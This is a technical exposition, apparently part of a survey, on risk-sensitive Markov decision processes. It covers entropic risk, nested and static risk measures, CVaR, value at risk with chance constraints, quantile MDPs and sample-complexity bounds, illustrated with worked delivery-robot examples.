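To prove this, define Q* by multiplying the probability of each run by exp(θC) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting Q* into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every Q,

E_Q[C] − (1/θ) KL(Q‖P) = ρ_θ(C) − (1/θ) KL(Q‖Q*).

Relative entropy is never negative, so the left side is at most ρ_θ(C) and reaches it when Q = Q*.

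For one shortcut at θ = 0.1, Q* raises the accident probability from 0.1 to 0.232. The mean cost under Q* is 2.32, and subtracting the penalty of 0.73 gives the entropic risk of 1.59. At θ = 0.5, the accident probability under Q* is 0.943. An operator can also use this probability to judge whether that θ is too cautious.

The formula also implies that if the true distribution has relative entropy at most δ from the model, the true mean cost is at most ρ_θ(C) + δ/θ. Suppose the real accident probability is 0.2, twice what the operator believes. The relative entropy is then 0.044, and at θ = 0.1 the bound is 1.59 + 0.44 = 2.03, slightly above the true mean of 2. An operator who estimated the probabilities from limited data therefore has a reason to use entropic risk even if they care only about the mean.

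The worst case also works step by step, because the relative entropy of a whole run is the expected sum of the relative entropies at each step. The recursion becomes a game in which the planner picks an action and an imaginary opponent picks the distribution μ of the next state:

Under exponential utility with risk parameter θ > 0, the optimal risk-adjusted cost from state x at time t satisfies Vₜ(x) = min over a of [ c(x, a) + max over μ of { Σ μ(y) Vₜ₊₁(y) − (1/θ) KL(μ‖p(· | x, a)) } ]. Here c(x, a) is the immediate cost of action a, p(· | x, a) is the model's distribution over the next state y, and μ is any alternative distribution over y. The best action minimizes the immediate cost plus the worst-case expected future cost, after subtracting a penalty for how far μ departs from p. A larger θ reduces this penalty, so distributions further from the model count more in the choice of action.

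Hernández-Hernández and Marcus transform the infinite-horizon equation into an equation for a game of this kind, called an Isaacs equation, and the lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* (2024) do the same for average cost. The game also shows why the risk can be infinite. In the process that ends with probability 0.1 after each step, the opponent can make the run certain to continue, at a relative entropy of ln(10/9) ≈ 0.105 per step. Each extra step then adds 1 to the cost, which the opponent wants to raise, but also brings the opponent a penalty of 0.105/θ. If θ exceeds 0.105, the opponent gains from every further step and never lets the run end.

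The criterion has two weaknesses as protection against modelling errors. The opponent can distort each step differently and incurs a separate penalty for each distortion, whereas a wrong estimate is usually wrong in the same way at every step. The relative entropy of such an error grows with the number of steps, and the guarantee weakens as it grows. The opponent also cannot introduce events that the model gives probability zero, because the relative entropy would be infinite. If the operator's model leaves out collisions with a second robot, no value of θ will make the first robot plan for them.

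## Risk measured step by step

The recursion for exponential utility is the Bellman recursion with the entropic risk of the next value in place of its mean. Other risk measures can go in the same place, and the recursion then defines the criterion. Andrzej Ruszczyński developed this idea for MDPs in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*. If ρ is a risk measure for a single step, the risk of a run is

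c(x₀, a₀) + ρ( c(x₁, a₁) + ρ( c(x₂, a₂) + … ) ).

Nested risk applies a risk measure ρ at each step to the outcome of the next step, treating the risk of everything after that as a known cost. Static risk applies ρ once, to the total cost C.

A risk measure applied at time t could depend on the whole history up to then, in which case a recursion over states would fail. Ruszczyński's solution was to let the one-step measure depend on the past only through the current state, as Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2014) explain in *Computational Methods for Risk-Averse Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*. A measure with this property is called a Markov risk measure.

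### The axioms of coherence

Ruszczyński also requires each one-step measure to be coherent, meaning it satisfies four axioms. In these axioms, Z and W are random costs, a is a fixed cost, β is zero or positive, and α lies between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ W in every outcome, ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(W) | A cost that is never higher is never riskier |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a | A certain extra cost adds exactly its own amount |
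| Convexity | ρ(αZ + (1 − α)W) ≤ αρ(Z) + (1 − α)ρ(W) | Spreading a load over two risks is no worse than the average of the two |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) | Doubling every cost doubles the risk, so the unit of cost does not matter |

*Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) describes the first two axioms as the minimum for any risk measure. The other two, convexity and homogeneity, are more debatable. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (Çavuş and Ruszczyński, 2012) says that convexity expresses the benefit of diversification and homogeneity expresses indifference to scale. Together, they imply that the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks. Value at risk violates this. In the two-delivery example, value at risk at level 0.9 is 0 for one shortcut, because the robot avoids an accident with probability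 0.9, but 10 for two shortcuts.

Entropic risk satisfies every axiom except positive homogeneity. At θ = 0.1, for example, doubling the cost of an accident tripled the risk of a shortcut. Ruszczyński's framework is therefore not a version of exponential utility, and results for coherent measures may not apply to entropic risk. Asienkiewicz and Jaśkiewicz (2017) make this point in *A Note on a New Class of Recursive Utilities* and develop the entropic case separately.

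Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst outcomes, is coherent. So is the mean–semideviation, which adds to the mean a penalty on costs above it:

ρ(Z) = E[Z] + κ E[max(Z − E[Z], 0)], with κ between 0 and 1.

The cost of one shortcut has a mean of 1 and exceeds it by 9 with probability 0.1, so for κ = 0.5 the shortcut's risk is 1 + 0.5 × (0.1 × 9) = 1.45.

### The recursions

Write ρₓₐ(V) for the one-step risk of V(y) when the next state y has the distribution p(· | x, a). For a finite horizon without discounting, V is zero after the last step, and at every earlier step

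Vₜ(x) = min over a of [ c(x, a) + ρₓₐ(Vₜ₊₁) ].

If the cost depends on the next state, it goes inside ρ together with Vₜ₊₁. With discounting and an infinite horizon, the equation is

V(x) = min over a of [ c(x, a) + γ ρₓₐ(V) ].

A coherent measure gives the same result whether γ is inside or outside ρ, because it is positively homogeneous. For entropic risk the position matters, because putting γ inside has the same effect as leaving it outside and lowering θ to γθ. With γ in either position, risk aversion stays the same at every step, whereas for the entropic risk of the discounted total, risk aversion has to shrink by a factor of γ at each step. Asienkiewicz and Jaśkiewicz put γ outside. Under their recursion with θ = 0.5, the delivery robot that switched to shortcuts after twelve detours takes the detour every time, but the value it minimizes is no longer the entropic risk of its discounted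 total.

Value iteration works as it does for the mean. Suppose two guesses V and W differ by at most m in any state. Then V ≤ W + m everywhere, so monotonicity and translation invariance give

ρₓₐ(V) ≤ ρₓₐ(W) + m,

and the same holds with V and W exchanged. Multiplying by γ reduces the gap to at most γm, and minimizing over actions cannot widen it. Each pass therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and the values converge to the unique solution of the equation. Choosing a minimizing action in each state gives an optimal stationary policy. In a finite MDP this argument needs neither convexity nor homogeneity, so it also covers the entropic recursion with γ outside.

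The minimum here is over single actions. Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012) show that a randomized policy can be strictly better if the risk measure also covers the random choice of action. Suppose one action costs 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, and another costs 17.7 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 7.7. Both have a mean–semideviation of 9.6 for κ = 1, but choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives 9.48. This cannot happen with CVaR, because the CVaR of a mixture is never below the average of the separate CVaRs.

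### Policy iteration and Newton's method

Policy iteration has to compute the value of each policy it tries. For expected cost, this means solving a system of linear equations. For nested risk, the value of a policy π solves

V(x) = c(x, π(x)) + γ ρₓ,π₍ₓ₎(V),

which is not linear, because V determines which next states count as bad. The equation has kinks where two states change places in that order. Ruszczyński solves it with a version of Newton's method that handles kinks, and proves that it converges from any starting point.

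For a coherent measure, each Newton step starts from the current guess for V, finds the reweighted transition probabilities that ρ uses to evaluate it, and solves the ordinary linear equations with those probabilities to get the next guess.

Suppose a machine is either working, at cost 0 per step, or worn, at cost 1. A working machine becomes worn with probability 0.1, a worn one recovers with probability 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The one-step risk measure is CVaR at level 0.5, the mean of the worse half of outcomes, which can at most double the probability of a bad next state. Starting from V = 0, all outcomes tie, so the first step can use the original probabilities. It gives the ordinary expected costs, 1.41 from the working state and 2.97 from the worn state. The worn state is worse, so the second step doubles the probability of reaching it or staying in it, to 0.2 and 1,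 and the values become 6.43 and 10. The worn state is still worse, so the probabilities stay the same and the solution is exact. Value iteration from zero needs 66 passes to bring both values within 0.01.

### A worst case chosen afresh at every step

The reweighting in this example is a general feature of coherent measures. For finitely many outcomes, every coherent measure is a worst-case mean over some set A of probability distributions:

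ρₓₐ(V) = max over q in A(x, a) of Σ q(y) V(y).

For CVaR at level τ, the set contains every distribution that multiplies no probability by more than 1/(1 − τ). At level 0.9 the limit is ten, so an accident with probability 0.1 can become certain. For the mean–semideviation with κ = 0.5, the worst distribution raises the accident's probability from 0.1 to 0.145.

Substituting the maximum into the discounted recursion gives

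V(x) = min over a of max over q in A(x, a) of [ c(x, a) + γ Σ q(y) V(y) ].

This is the equation of a robust MDP, in which an imaginary opponent picks the transition probabilities after seeing the state and the action. The opponent for entropic risk could pick any distribution that the model did not rule out, but incurred a penalty for departing from the model. This opponent must choose from A but incurs no penalty. Bäuerle and Glauner use the equivalence to interpret the whole nested risk as the highest mean total cost under any model that the opponent can build from its choices at each step.

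*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) explains that the set of models must be rectangular for the worst case to have a recursive structure and be time consistent. In a rectangular set, what the opponent picks in one state does not restrict what it may pick in another. Such sets are often too pessimistic about errors in a model. Suppose an east wind makes one road dangerous and the other safe, and a west wind does the opposite. No wind makes both roads dangerous, but a rectangular set that allows for either wind on each road also allows for both dangers at once.

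### What the number measures

For two shortcuts, nested CVaR at level 0.9 is 20. At the second delivery, the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly the accidents, so the risk is 10. At the first delivery they are again exactly the accidents, and adding the 10 still to come gives 20. Static CVaR is the mean of the worst 10% of whole runs. These are the 1% with two accidents and another 9% with one, so

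(0.01 × 20 + 0.09 × 10) / 0.1 = 11.

In the robust interpretation, the static opponent can multiply the probability of a whole run by at most ten. The nested opponent can apply up to that factor at each delivery, so it can raise the probability of two accidents from 0.01 to 1.

The size of the gap depends on the measure.

| One-step measure | One shortcut | Two shortcuts, static | Two shortcuts, nested |
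|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean–semideviation, κ = 0.5 | 1.45 | 2.81 | 2.90 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| CVaR, level 0.9 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| Value at risk, level 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

For two shortcuts, the nested figure is always twice the figure for one, because the risk of the second trip is the same whether or not the first went well. Nested CVaR therefore becomes more extreme as the run gets longer. With ten shortcuts, it is 100, a total that occurs once in ten billion runs, while static CVaR is about 28. Nested value at risk instead understates the risk, staying at 0 for any number of shortcuts even though an accident becomes almost certain as the number grows.

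The gap also affects decisions. Suppose an operator compares two shortcuts with two detours, and each shortcut brings an extra reward worth g units of cost. The detours have zero cost, so the shortcuts are better if their total extra reward, 2g, exceeds their risk. That risk is 11 under static CVaR and 20 under nested CVaR, so g must exceed 5.5 under the first measure and 10 under the second.

Nested CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR. Suppose the robot makes a single trip by a shortcut with the usual accident probability of 0.1, but first learns whether the road is icy. Ice has a probability of 0.05 and makes an accident certain. Without ice, the accident probability is 1/19. Static CVaR at level 0.9 is 10, as before. Once the robot knows the road's condition, CVaR is 10 if the road is icy and 5.3 if it is clear. Nested CVaR is the mean of the worst 10% of these values, which is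 7.6. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) points out that, in general, iterating a risk measure need not give an upper or a lower bound on its static value. The paper also derives the tightest nested upper bound on a static measure, which uses CVaR at levels that become stricter over time.

Nested risk thus depends on when information arrives, even if nobody can act on it. With the same costs and probabilities, the nested CVaR of two shortcuts is 11 if the operator discovers accidents only after both deliveries, but 20 if the robot reports each accident at once. A modeller can also change the result by dividing a trip into more steps.

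### Why entropic risk gives the same answer both ways

Let C₁ be the cost of the first trip and C₂ the cost of the second. Without discounting, the nested entropic risk is the risk of C₁ plus the conditional entropic risk of C₂. The outer measure exponentiates this sum, which cancels the logarithm in the inner one:

(1/θ) ln E[ exp(θC₁) × E[exp(θC₂) | first trip] ] = (1/θ) ln E[exp(θ(C₁ + C₂))].

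The equality holds because the mean of a conditional mean is the overall mean. It extends to any number of steps, as long as θ stays the same. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) identifies constant risk aversion as the condition for entropic risk to be time consistent.

A theorem of Kupper and Schachermayer shows that this agreement is exceptional. If a risk measure is time consistent, assigns a positive risk to every possible loss, and depends at the start only on the distribution of the total, then it must be entropic, with the mean as the limiting case θ = 0. The original theorem is for infinite horizons, but Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) prove in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that two periods are enough.

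Beiglböck and colleagues accept that a risk measure can depend on timing, because they consider a loss that becomes known early and one that stays uncertain until the end to be different risks, even if their distributions agree. They show that, under a continuity condition, a time-consistent measure depends only on probabilities and the flow of information exactly when it is nested and each step uses only the conditional distribution of the next value. Their argument for counting timing is good for a bank that must hold reserves against its current risk estimate, but weaker for the delivery robot. The recursion already accounts for anything useful the robot can do with early information, because the robot chooses each action after the information arrives. An operator who cares about the damage at the end of the run has no reason to count two accidents as worse because the robot reported the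 first one promptly.

### When nested risk is the right choice

The main argument for nested risk is that its plans are time consistent, like those for expected cost, because the recursion finds the best action in every state. The policy depends only on the current state, and on the time if the horizon is finite, not on the cost so far. Ruszczyński also derives the nested form from time consistency and monotonicity, so a designer who requires both has little choice but to use it.

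Mortensen and Talebi (2026) add in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* that a static criterion can let an agent enter a very dangerous state as long as the risk of the whole run remains acceptable. Nested risk discourages this at every step, which they say can be desirable or too conservative.

The objection that the number is hard to interpret can be only partly answered. A nested CVaR of 20 is the worst-case mean total cost when accident probabilities can be up to ten times their modelled values at every step. An engineer who distrusts the transition probabilities may want this figure. It is of little use to a regulator who wants to know how bad the worst tenth of runs will be if the model is right. Nested risk is therefore better suited to choosing cautious actions than to certifying a limit on total harm.

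Long undiscounted runs make the problem worse. Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2014) consider a process that costs 1 per step and ends with probability p after each one. Nested CVaR is infinite at any level τ ≥ p, because the opponent can make the process continue forever. With p = 0.1, the mean cost is 10 and static CVaR at level 0.9 is about 32, but nested CVaR is infinite even at level 0.1, which leaves out only the best tenth of outcomes at each step. At level 0.05, nested CVaR is 19. To exclude infinite values, Çavuş and Ruszczyński require the expected time to the end to stay bounded under every reweighting the opponent can choose. A designer has to check this condition for the risk measure as well as the process, because it can fail even if every run is certain to end.

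### How much data the recursion needs

If the transition probabilities are unknown, a learner can estimate them and run value iteration on the estimated model. Mortensen and Talebi, in work first released in 2025, analyse this method for nested entropic risk with discounting. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. Write H for 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. Apart from logarithmic factors, and for small ε, estimating the optimal values to within ε takes at most about

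SA H² exp(2θH) / (ε²θ²)

samples for S states and A actions. Mortensen and Talebi also prove that in the worst case every method needs at least about

SA exp(θH) / (ε²θ²).

Without risk aversion, the number grows only as H³.

A simple case shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose an action leads either to a state that earns 1 forever, worth H, or to one that earns nothing. Under exponential utility, the two outcomes have disutilities of exp(−θH) and 1. If the bad outcome has a probability of exp(−θH), it contributes about as much to the mean disutility as the good outcome does, and lowers the value of the action by ln(2)/θ. For θ = 1 and γ = 0.95, a bad outcome with a probability of one in 485 million lowers the value from 20 to 19.3. A learner typically needs hundreds of millions of samples to see that outcome even once. These values are not unusual, since rescaling the delivery robot's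 costs from the range 0–10 to the range 0–1 changes its θ from 0.1 to 1.

Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, keep the algorithm and improve the analysis. Their upper bound is

SA H² exp(θH) / (ε²θ²),

so its exponential factor now matches the lower bound. For θ = 1 and γ = 0.95, this factor falls from about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 485 million. The earlier proof bounded the error in the estimated mean disutility using only the range of possible values. The new one also uses the variance, which has to be small when the mean is small. This is the case in which errors matter most, because the criterion takes a logarithm. The bounds for values still differ by a factor of H². For finding a good policy, both upper bounds carry a further factor of S or H², whichever is smaller.

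Bahrami and colleagues also compare their result with Essakine and Vernade's bound for finite horizons. That bound has the same exponential dependence, but its proof does not carry over. Without discounting, the exponential of the value is linear in the transition probabilities. With γ outside the risk measure, the recursion raises the mean exponential to the power γ, which breaks this linearity.

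The bounds are for the hardest MDPs, and many problems will need far less data. Mortensen and Talebi tested the method on RiverSwim, a standard chain of states with a small reward that is easy to reach and a large one at the far end. With 8 states and γ = 0.95, they used between 160 and 1,600 samples and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Greater risk aversion required more samples for a given accuracy, and even raising θ from 1 to 1.25 made a large difference.

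## Value at risk and the probability of exceeding a threshold

An operator who has to explain a safety limit to outsiders will often state it as a frequency, for example that harm may exceed a given amount in at most 5% of runs. Value at risk (VaR), the smallest total that a run stays within with a chosen probability, expresses the same requirement as an amount. At level τ it is

VaR_τ(C) = min { z : P(C ≤ z) ≥ τ }.

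For any threshold z,

VaR_τ(C) ≤ z exactly when P(C > z) ≤ 1 − τ.

Requiring the VaR to be at most z is the same as requiring that a run's total exceed z with probability at most 1 − τ, which is called a chance constraint. If the total exceeds z with probability at most 1 − τ, then z belongs to the set in the definition of VaR, so the minimum of that set, the VaR, is at most z. Conversely, if the VaR is at most z, the total is at least as likely to stay within z as within the VaR, and it stays within the VaR with probability at least τ.

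Ma and Yu (2016) distinguish two planning problems in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*. The planner can fix the probability of staying within a threshold and look for the lowest such threshold, or fix the threshold and look for the highest probability of staying within it. Solving the second problem for a series of thresholds also solves the first. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016) use this approach in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*. They mention that Amazon manages its cloud services by the 99.9% quantile.

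### Combined risks and severe accidents

VaR is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of a sum can exceed the sum of the VaRs. In the two-delivery example, the VaR at level 0.9 is 0 for one shortcut but 10 for two. A value of 10 is reasonable for the two trips together, since 19% of runs have an accident. The problem arises when an organisation checks its risks one at a time. If ten robots take one shortcut each, every robot passes a test that requires a VaR of 0, but the fleet has a VaR of 20 and at least one accident with probability 0.65. At level 0.95, the VaR is 10 for both one shortcut and two, so the second shortcut adds nothing to the measured risk.

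VaR can also favour concentrated risks. Of the three earlier policies with a mean cost of 1, only the one that uses a single coin toss for both deliveries has a VaR of 0 at level 0.904. That policy is also the most likely to end in two accidents.

VaR also does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. If an accident costs 1,000 instead of 10, the mean cost of a shortcut rises from 1 to 100, but its VaR at level 0.9 is still 0. A planner who minimizes VaR would therefore prefer this shortcut to a road that always costs 1. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, quote a description of VaR as "seductive, but dangerous". VaR is more dangerous in planning than in measurement, because an optimizer searches many policies and will pick one that moves harm into the outcomes beyond the VaR if that lowers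 the VaR.

Ignoring severity is acceptable when all outcomes beyond the threshold are about equally bad, as when a truck misses a strict deadline or a battery runs out. It can also be sensible when data are limited, because checking a VaR limit at level 0.9 only requires counting how many of 1,000 runs exceed it, whereas estimating the average size of rare disasters takes far more observations. According to *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024), the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank regulation, kept VaR for one type of credit risk because it is easy to check against past data. Where severity varies and the policy influences it, a single VaR limit is not enough. The operator could add a second limit with a higher threshold and a much smaller permitted probability, such as a one-in-a-million chance of a cost above 1,000.

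### Planning with the remaining allowance

The best action depends on the cost accumulated so far as well as the current state, because the accumulated cost determines whether the next cost breaks the limit. Suppose the robot has three deliveries, every detour costs 5 in wear, and the aim is to keep the total within 10. Three detours would exceed the limit, at a cost of 15. The best policy begins with a shortcut. If that goes well, the robot takes two detours and finishes at exactly 10. If it has an accident, a detour would take the total over 10, so it must take two more shortcuts, which both go well with probability 0.81. The probability of success is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.981. The best plan that ignores the outcome of the first trip is to take three shortcuts, which succeeds with probability 0.972.

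To find such policies, the planner adds the remaining allowance b to the state, as for a hard budget. Let Fₜ(x, b) be the highest probability that the costs from time t onward, starting in x, add up to at most b. After the last step F is 1 if b is zero or more and 0 otherwise. At every earlier step,

Fₜ(x, b) = max over a of Σ p(y | x, a) Fₜ₊₁(y, b − c(x, a, y)).

With discounting, the new allowance is (b − c(x, a, y))/γ. The recursion adds a maximum over actions to the one that Defourny and colleagues gave for the distribution of a fixed policy. Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham show in *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs* that a deterministic policy on the extended state is optimal.

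As accumulated cost nears the threshold, either caution or risk-taking can be optimal, depending on whether the agent still has a safe way to finish within the allowance. Hou and colleagues suggest that an agent can take more risks while its accumulated cost is small and should avoid them near the threshold. In the three-delivery example, the robot is instead cautious after a good start and gambles after an accident, when only a gamble can still succeed.

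This recursion must use the cost that actually occurs, not its average over next states. Ma and Yu show the error that averaging causes in a small inventory problem with rewards. A shop with room for two items trades for two periods and aims to earn at least 9. The best policy succeeds with probability 0.3125, but the calculated probability falls to 0.1875 when the rewards are averaged. In the averaged model, the shop can reach 9 only if it sells nothing in the first period, but with the actual rewards those runs always fall short.

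To maximize reward under a chance limit, a planner can assign a cost of 1 at the end of every run that exceeds its allowance. The chance limit then becomes a limit of 1 − τ on the expected cost, so the linear program for expected-cost limits applies on the extended state. As with other expected-cost limits, the best policy may have to randomize.

If the robot in the original two-delivery example must avoid all accidents with probability at least 0.9, the best policy, even among randomized ones, is again to take the first shortcut, and the second only after an accident. The reason is different this time. After one accident the robot has already broken the limit, and a second accident would not change that, so it takes the shortcut for the higher reward. To discourage this, a designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for every accident, or also limit the probability of two accidents.

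### How much computation this takes

If all costs are whole numbers and the threshold is B, each original state becomes B + 1 extended states. Since costs are never negative, the allowance never rises during a run. Hou and colleagues use this to speed up the calculation by starting with an allowance of 0 and finishing each allowance before moving to the next higher one. Their test problems had 10,000 states and step costs between 0 and 100. With the threshold set at the lowest achievable mean cost, ordinary value iteration on the extended states took 478 seconds and the ordered method took 10. The best policy stayed within the threshold with probability only 0.64. The ordered method also solves the problem for every lower threshold, so the planner can read off the lowest possible VaR for any level up to 0.64.

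*Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* instead uses policy iteration to find the lowest VaR. Each iteration computes the VaR of the current policy, then finds the policy with the highest probability of a total strictly below that VaR. If this probability is at least τ, the new policy has a lower VaR and the procedure continues. Otherwise the current policy is optimal. In the three-delivery example at level 0.95, the planner might start with three detours, which have a VaR of 15. The adaptive policy stays below 15 with probability 0.981, and its VaR is 10. No policy stays below 10 with probability above 0.81, so the search ends with the adaptive policy.

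The same paper also covers systems that run forever, where the goal concerns a quantile of the cost per step instead of the total. Assigning a value of 1 to each step whose cost exceeds the threshold, and 0 to the others, gives an ordinary average-cost MDP, so the best policy needs no memory.

When the total can take many values, exact calculation can be infeasible. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) shows that deciding whether a cost condition holds with more than a given probability is PP-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP, even if the process never revisits a state and involves no decisions. McMahan's method of rounding cost allowances also gives a polynomial-time approximation for chance limits.

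### Tracking a risk level instead of a cost

The extended state can also hold a required probability in place of an allowance. Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017), in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*, developed this method for rewards. For costs, let Vₜ(x, τ) be the lowest VaR at level τ of the costs from time t onward. If the total must stay within z with probability τ, the probability of doing so may differ between next states, as long as its average is at least τ. Writing τ_y for the level required in next state y gives

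Vₜ(x, τ) = min over a and all τ_y of max over y of [ c(x, a, y) + Vₜ₊₁(y, τ_y) ],

subject to Σ p(y | x, a) τ_y ≥ τ.

A level of 0 imposes no requirement, so the maximum leaves out next states with that level. To find the best levels, the planner can set every level to 1, then repeatedly lower the level of the next state with the highest value until the average level reaches τ.

In the three-delivery example, a robot that starts at level 0.95 can continue at level 1 after a safe first trip and at level 0.5 after an accident, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If it keeps the level at 0.95 and plans again after an accident, two detours and two shortcuts are tied, because both have a VaR of 10. If it then takes the detours, every run with an accident on the first trip has a total cost of 20, and the VaR of the whole policy rises from 10 to 20. Li and colleagues note more generally that optimizing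 a quantile requires changing the level along the way, which is why VaR at a fixed level is not time consistent.

One backward pass computes the best value for every level. With T steps and whole-number rewards of at most R in size, Li and colleagues give a running time on the order of AST × max(RT, S). This applies when each action has few possible next states; with many, combining their value functions takes longer. If rewards are not whole numbers, the value functions can become exponentially complicated, so Li and colleagues suggest rounding the rewards or storing the values at, say, 10,000 evenly spaced levels.

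Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, found an error in Li and colleagues' original recursion. A level can have more than one quantile. For one shortcut, the probability of no accident is exactly 0.9, so every number from 0 to 10 is a quantile at level 0.9. The definition of VaR used here takes the smallest, 0. Li and colleagues defined their objective as the lower quantile of reward, which corresponds to the largest cost, 10, but their recursion has a constraint with "at least" in cost terms, which gives 0. Hau and colleagues show that Li and colleagues' objective requires a strict inequality, while the weak one is right for VaR as defined here. The difference matters only when a cumulative probability equals the chosen level, but this happens easily in small models with round numbers. An operator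 should be wary of such a level anyway, because raising it from 0.9 to 0.901 also changes the VaR from 0 to 10.

The original problem is to choose a whole policy and then compute its VaR, but the recursion chooses the best continuation separately for each next state and level. Hau and colleagues explain why both approaches give the same answer. For a fixed policy, VaR is the lowest value that any permitted assignment of levels can achieve. Choosing the policy is also a minimization, and two minimizations can be done in either order. The maximum over next states does not prevent this, because the agent can use a different continuation in each state. For conditional value at risk, choosing the levels is a maximization, and exchanging it with the choice of policy can give a wrong answer.

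### Learning quantiles from experience

The risk-level recursion needs the transition probabilities for its constraint. The 2024 paper by Hau and colleagues removes this requirement by drawing the next level at random. Let q(x, τ, a) be the lowest VaR after taking action a in state x. Then

q(x, τ, a) = VaR_τ [ c(x, a) + γ min over a′ of q(y, u, a′) ],

where y is the random next state and u is uniform between 0 and 1. This works because a quantile at a uniformly random level is a random draw from the distribution itself.

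An agent can therefore learn q from observed transitions. The agent raises its estimate by an amount proportional to τ when a sampled value is above the estimate, and lowers it by an amount proportional to 1 − τ when the value is below. These adjustments balance when a fraction τ of the samples lies below the estimate. Hau and colleagues smooth these steps so that the estimates converge to unique values even when the quantile is not unique. While acting, the agent uses the cost of each step to work out the level at which to continue.

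Hau and colleagues tested the underlying recursion on seven small problems with 100 steps and γ = 0.9, using 4,096 levels and 10,000 simulated runs per policy. The table shows the 25% quantile of total reward for five of the problems, and higher values are better.

| Problem | Risk-level recursion | Maximizing the mean | Nested VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walk | −9.11 | −9.72 | −86.10 |
| Inventory (first version) | 237.05 | 234.60 | 202.49 |
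| Machine replacement | −2.84 | −2.95 | −20.00 |
| RiverSwim | 50.0 | 32.8 | 50.0 |
| Gambler's ruin | 4.78 | 3.14 | 0.00 |

In three of the five problems, maximizing the mean came close to the best quantile, while nested VaR did much worse. This is a good reason for an operator to check the mean-maximizing policy first. In separate tests with 256 levels, the learned values approached the planner's as the number of samples grew.

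Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, extend the approach to an actor-critic method, which learns a policy and a value function together. They use it to help optimize conditional value at risk. The standard gradient method for this updates the policy using only the worst runs in each batch, whereas quantile learning can use all of them. Their final policy depends only on the current state, which makes it easier to learn but loses any benefit of remembering past costs.

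### Bounds from exponential utility

Exponential utility needs neither an allowance nor a risk level in the state, so it offers a cheaper way to approximate VaR. The bound on P(C ≥ z) from the section on exponential utility, known as the Chernoff bound, is exp(−θ(z − ρ_θ(C))). Setting it equal to 1 − τ and solving for z gives an upper bound on VaR for each positive θ. The lowest of these bounds is the entropic value at risk (EVaR):

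EVaR_τ(C) = inf over θ > 0 of [ ρ_θ(C) + (1/θ) ln(1/(1 − τ)) ].

EVaR is never below conditional value at risk, which is never below VaR. For two shortcuts at level 0.9, EVaR is 14.8, conditional value at risk is 11 and VaR is 10. For one shortcut at the same level, EVaR and conditional value at risk are both 10 and VaR is 0, so EVaR can be a very loose upper bound on VaR. EVaR is the highest mean cost under any model whose relative entropy from the operator's model is at most ln(1/(1 − τ)). Unlike entropic risk with a fixed θ, EVaR is coherent, so doubling every cost doubles its value.

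To minimize EVaR, a planner can solve the entropic recursion for many values of θ and keep the policy with the lowest bound. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), by Marthe and three co-authors, shows how to avoid most of this repetition. The optimal policy changes only at a finite number of values of θ, called breakpoints, and typically in only one state at one time step. The paper's algorithm, DOLFIN, works backward through the time steps and finds the breakpoints in each state. At a given θ, it computes how much worse each alternative action is than the best one. It uses the smallest difference to calculate how far θ can move without changing the best action, then moves θ that far and repeats the calculation. Close to a breakpoint, it uses a small fixed step instead. In one test, DOLFIN needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than a regular grid.

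The result is a list of every policy that is optimal for some θ, which the paper calls the optimality front. The planner can then compute each policy's VaR directly instead of relying on the bound. To see why this helps, suppose the delivery robot's second shortcut has an accident probability of 0.11, slightly higher than the first's, and one unit of reward is again worth two of cost. The table gives both measures at level 0.9 for cost minus twice the reward, so lower is better.

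| Policy | Optimal for θ | VaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts | below 0.132 | 2 | 7.0 |
| First shortcut only | 0.132 to 0.151 | −6 | 4 |
| Two detours | above 0.151 | −4 | −4 |

Minimizing EVaR leads to two detours, but the policy with the lowest VaR takes only the first shortcut. This policy is optimal only in a narrow range of θ, so a coarse grid of θ values could miss it.

The paper tests the method on a shop that can hold 10 items and starts empty. In each of 10 periods the shop orders stock, and demand follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 5. Each sale brings in 4, each item in stock costs 1 to keep, and an order costs 3 plus 2 per item. DOLFIN found 20 policies. The table shows how many runs per million end with a profit at or below a given fraction of the highest achievable mean profit.

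| Method | 0.25 of the mean | 0.33 of the mean | 0.5 of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy in the front | 12.6 | 84 | 3,260 |
| Policy with the lowest Chernoff bound | 23.3 | 118 | 3,280 |
| Maximizing the mean | 111 | 424 | 5,730 |
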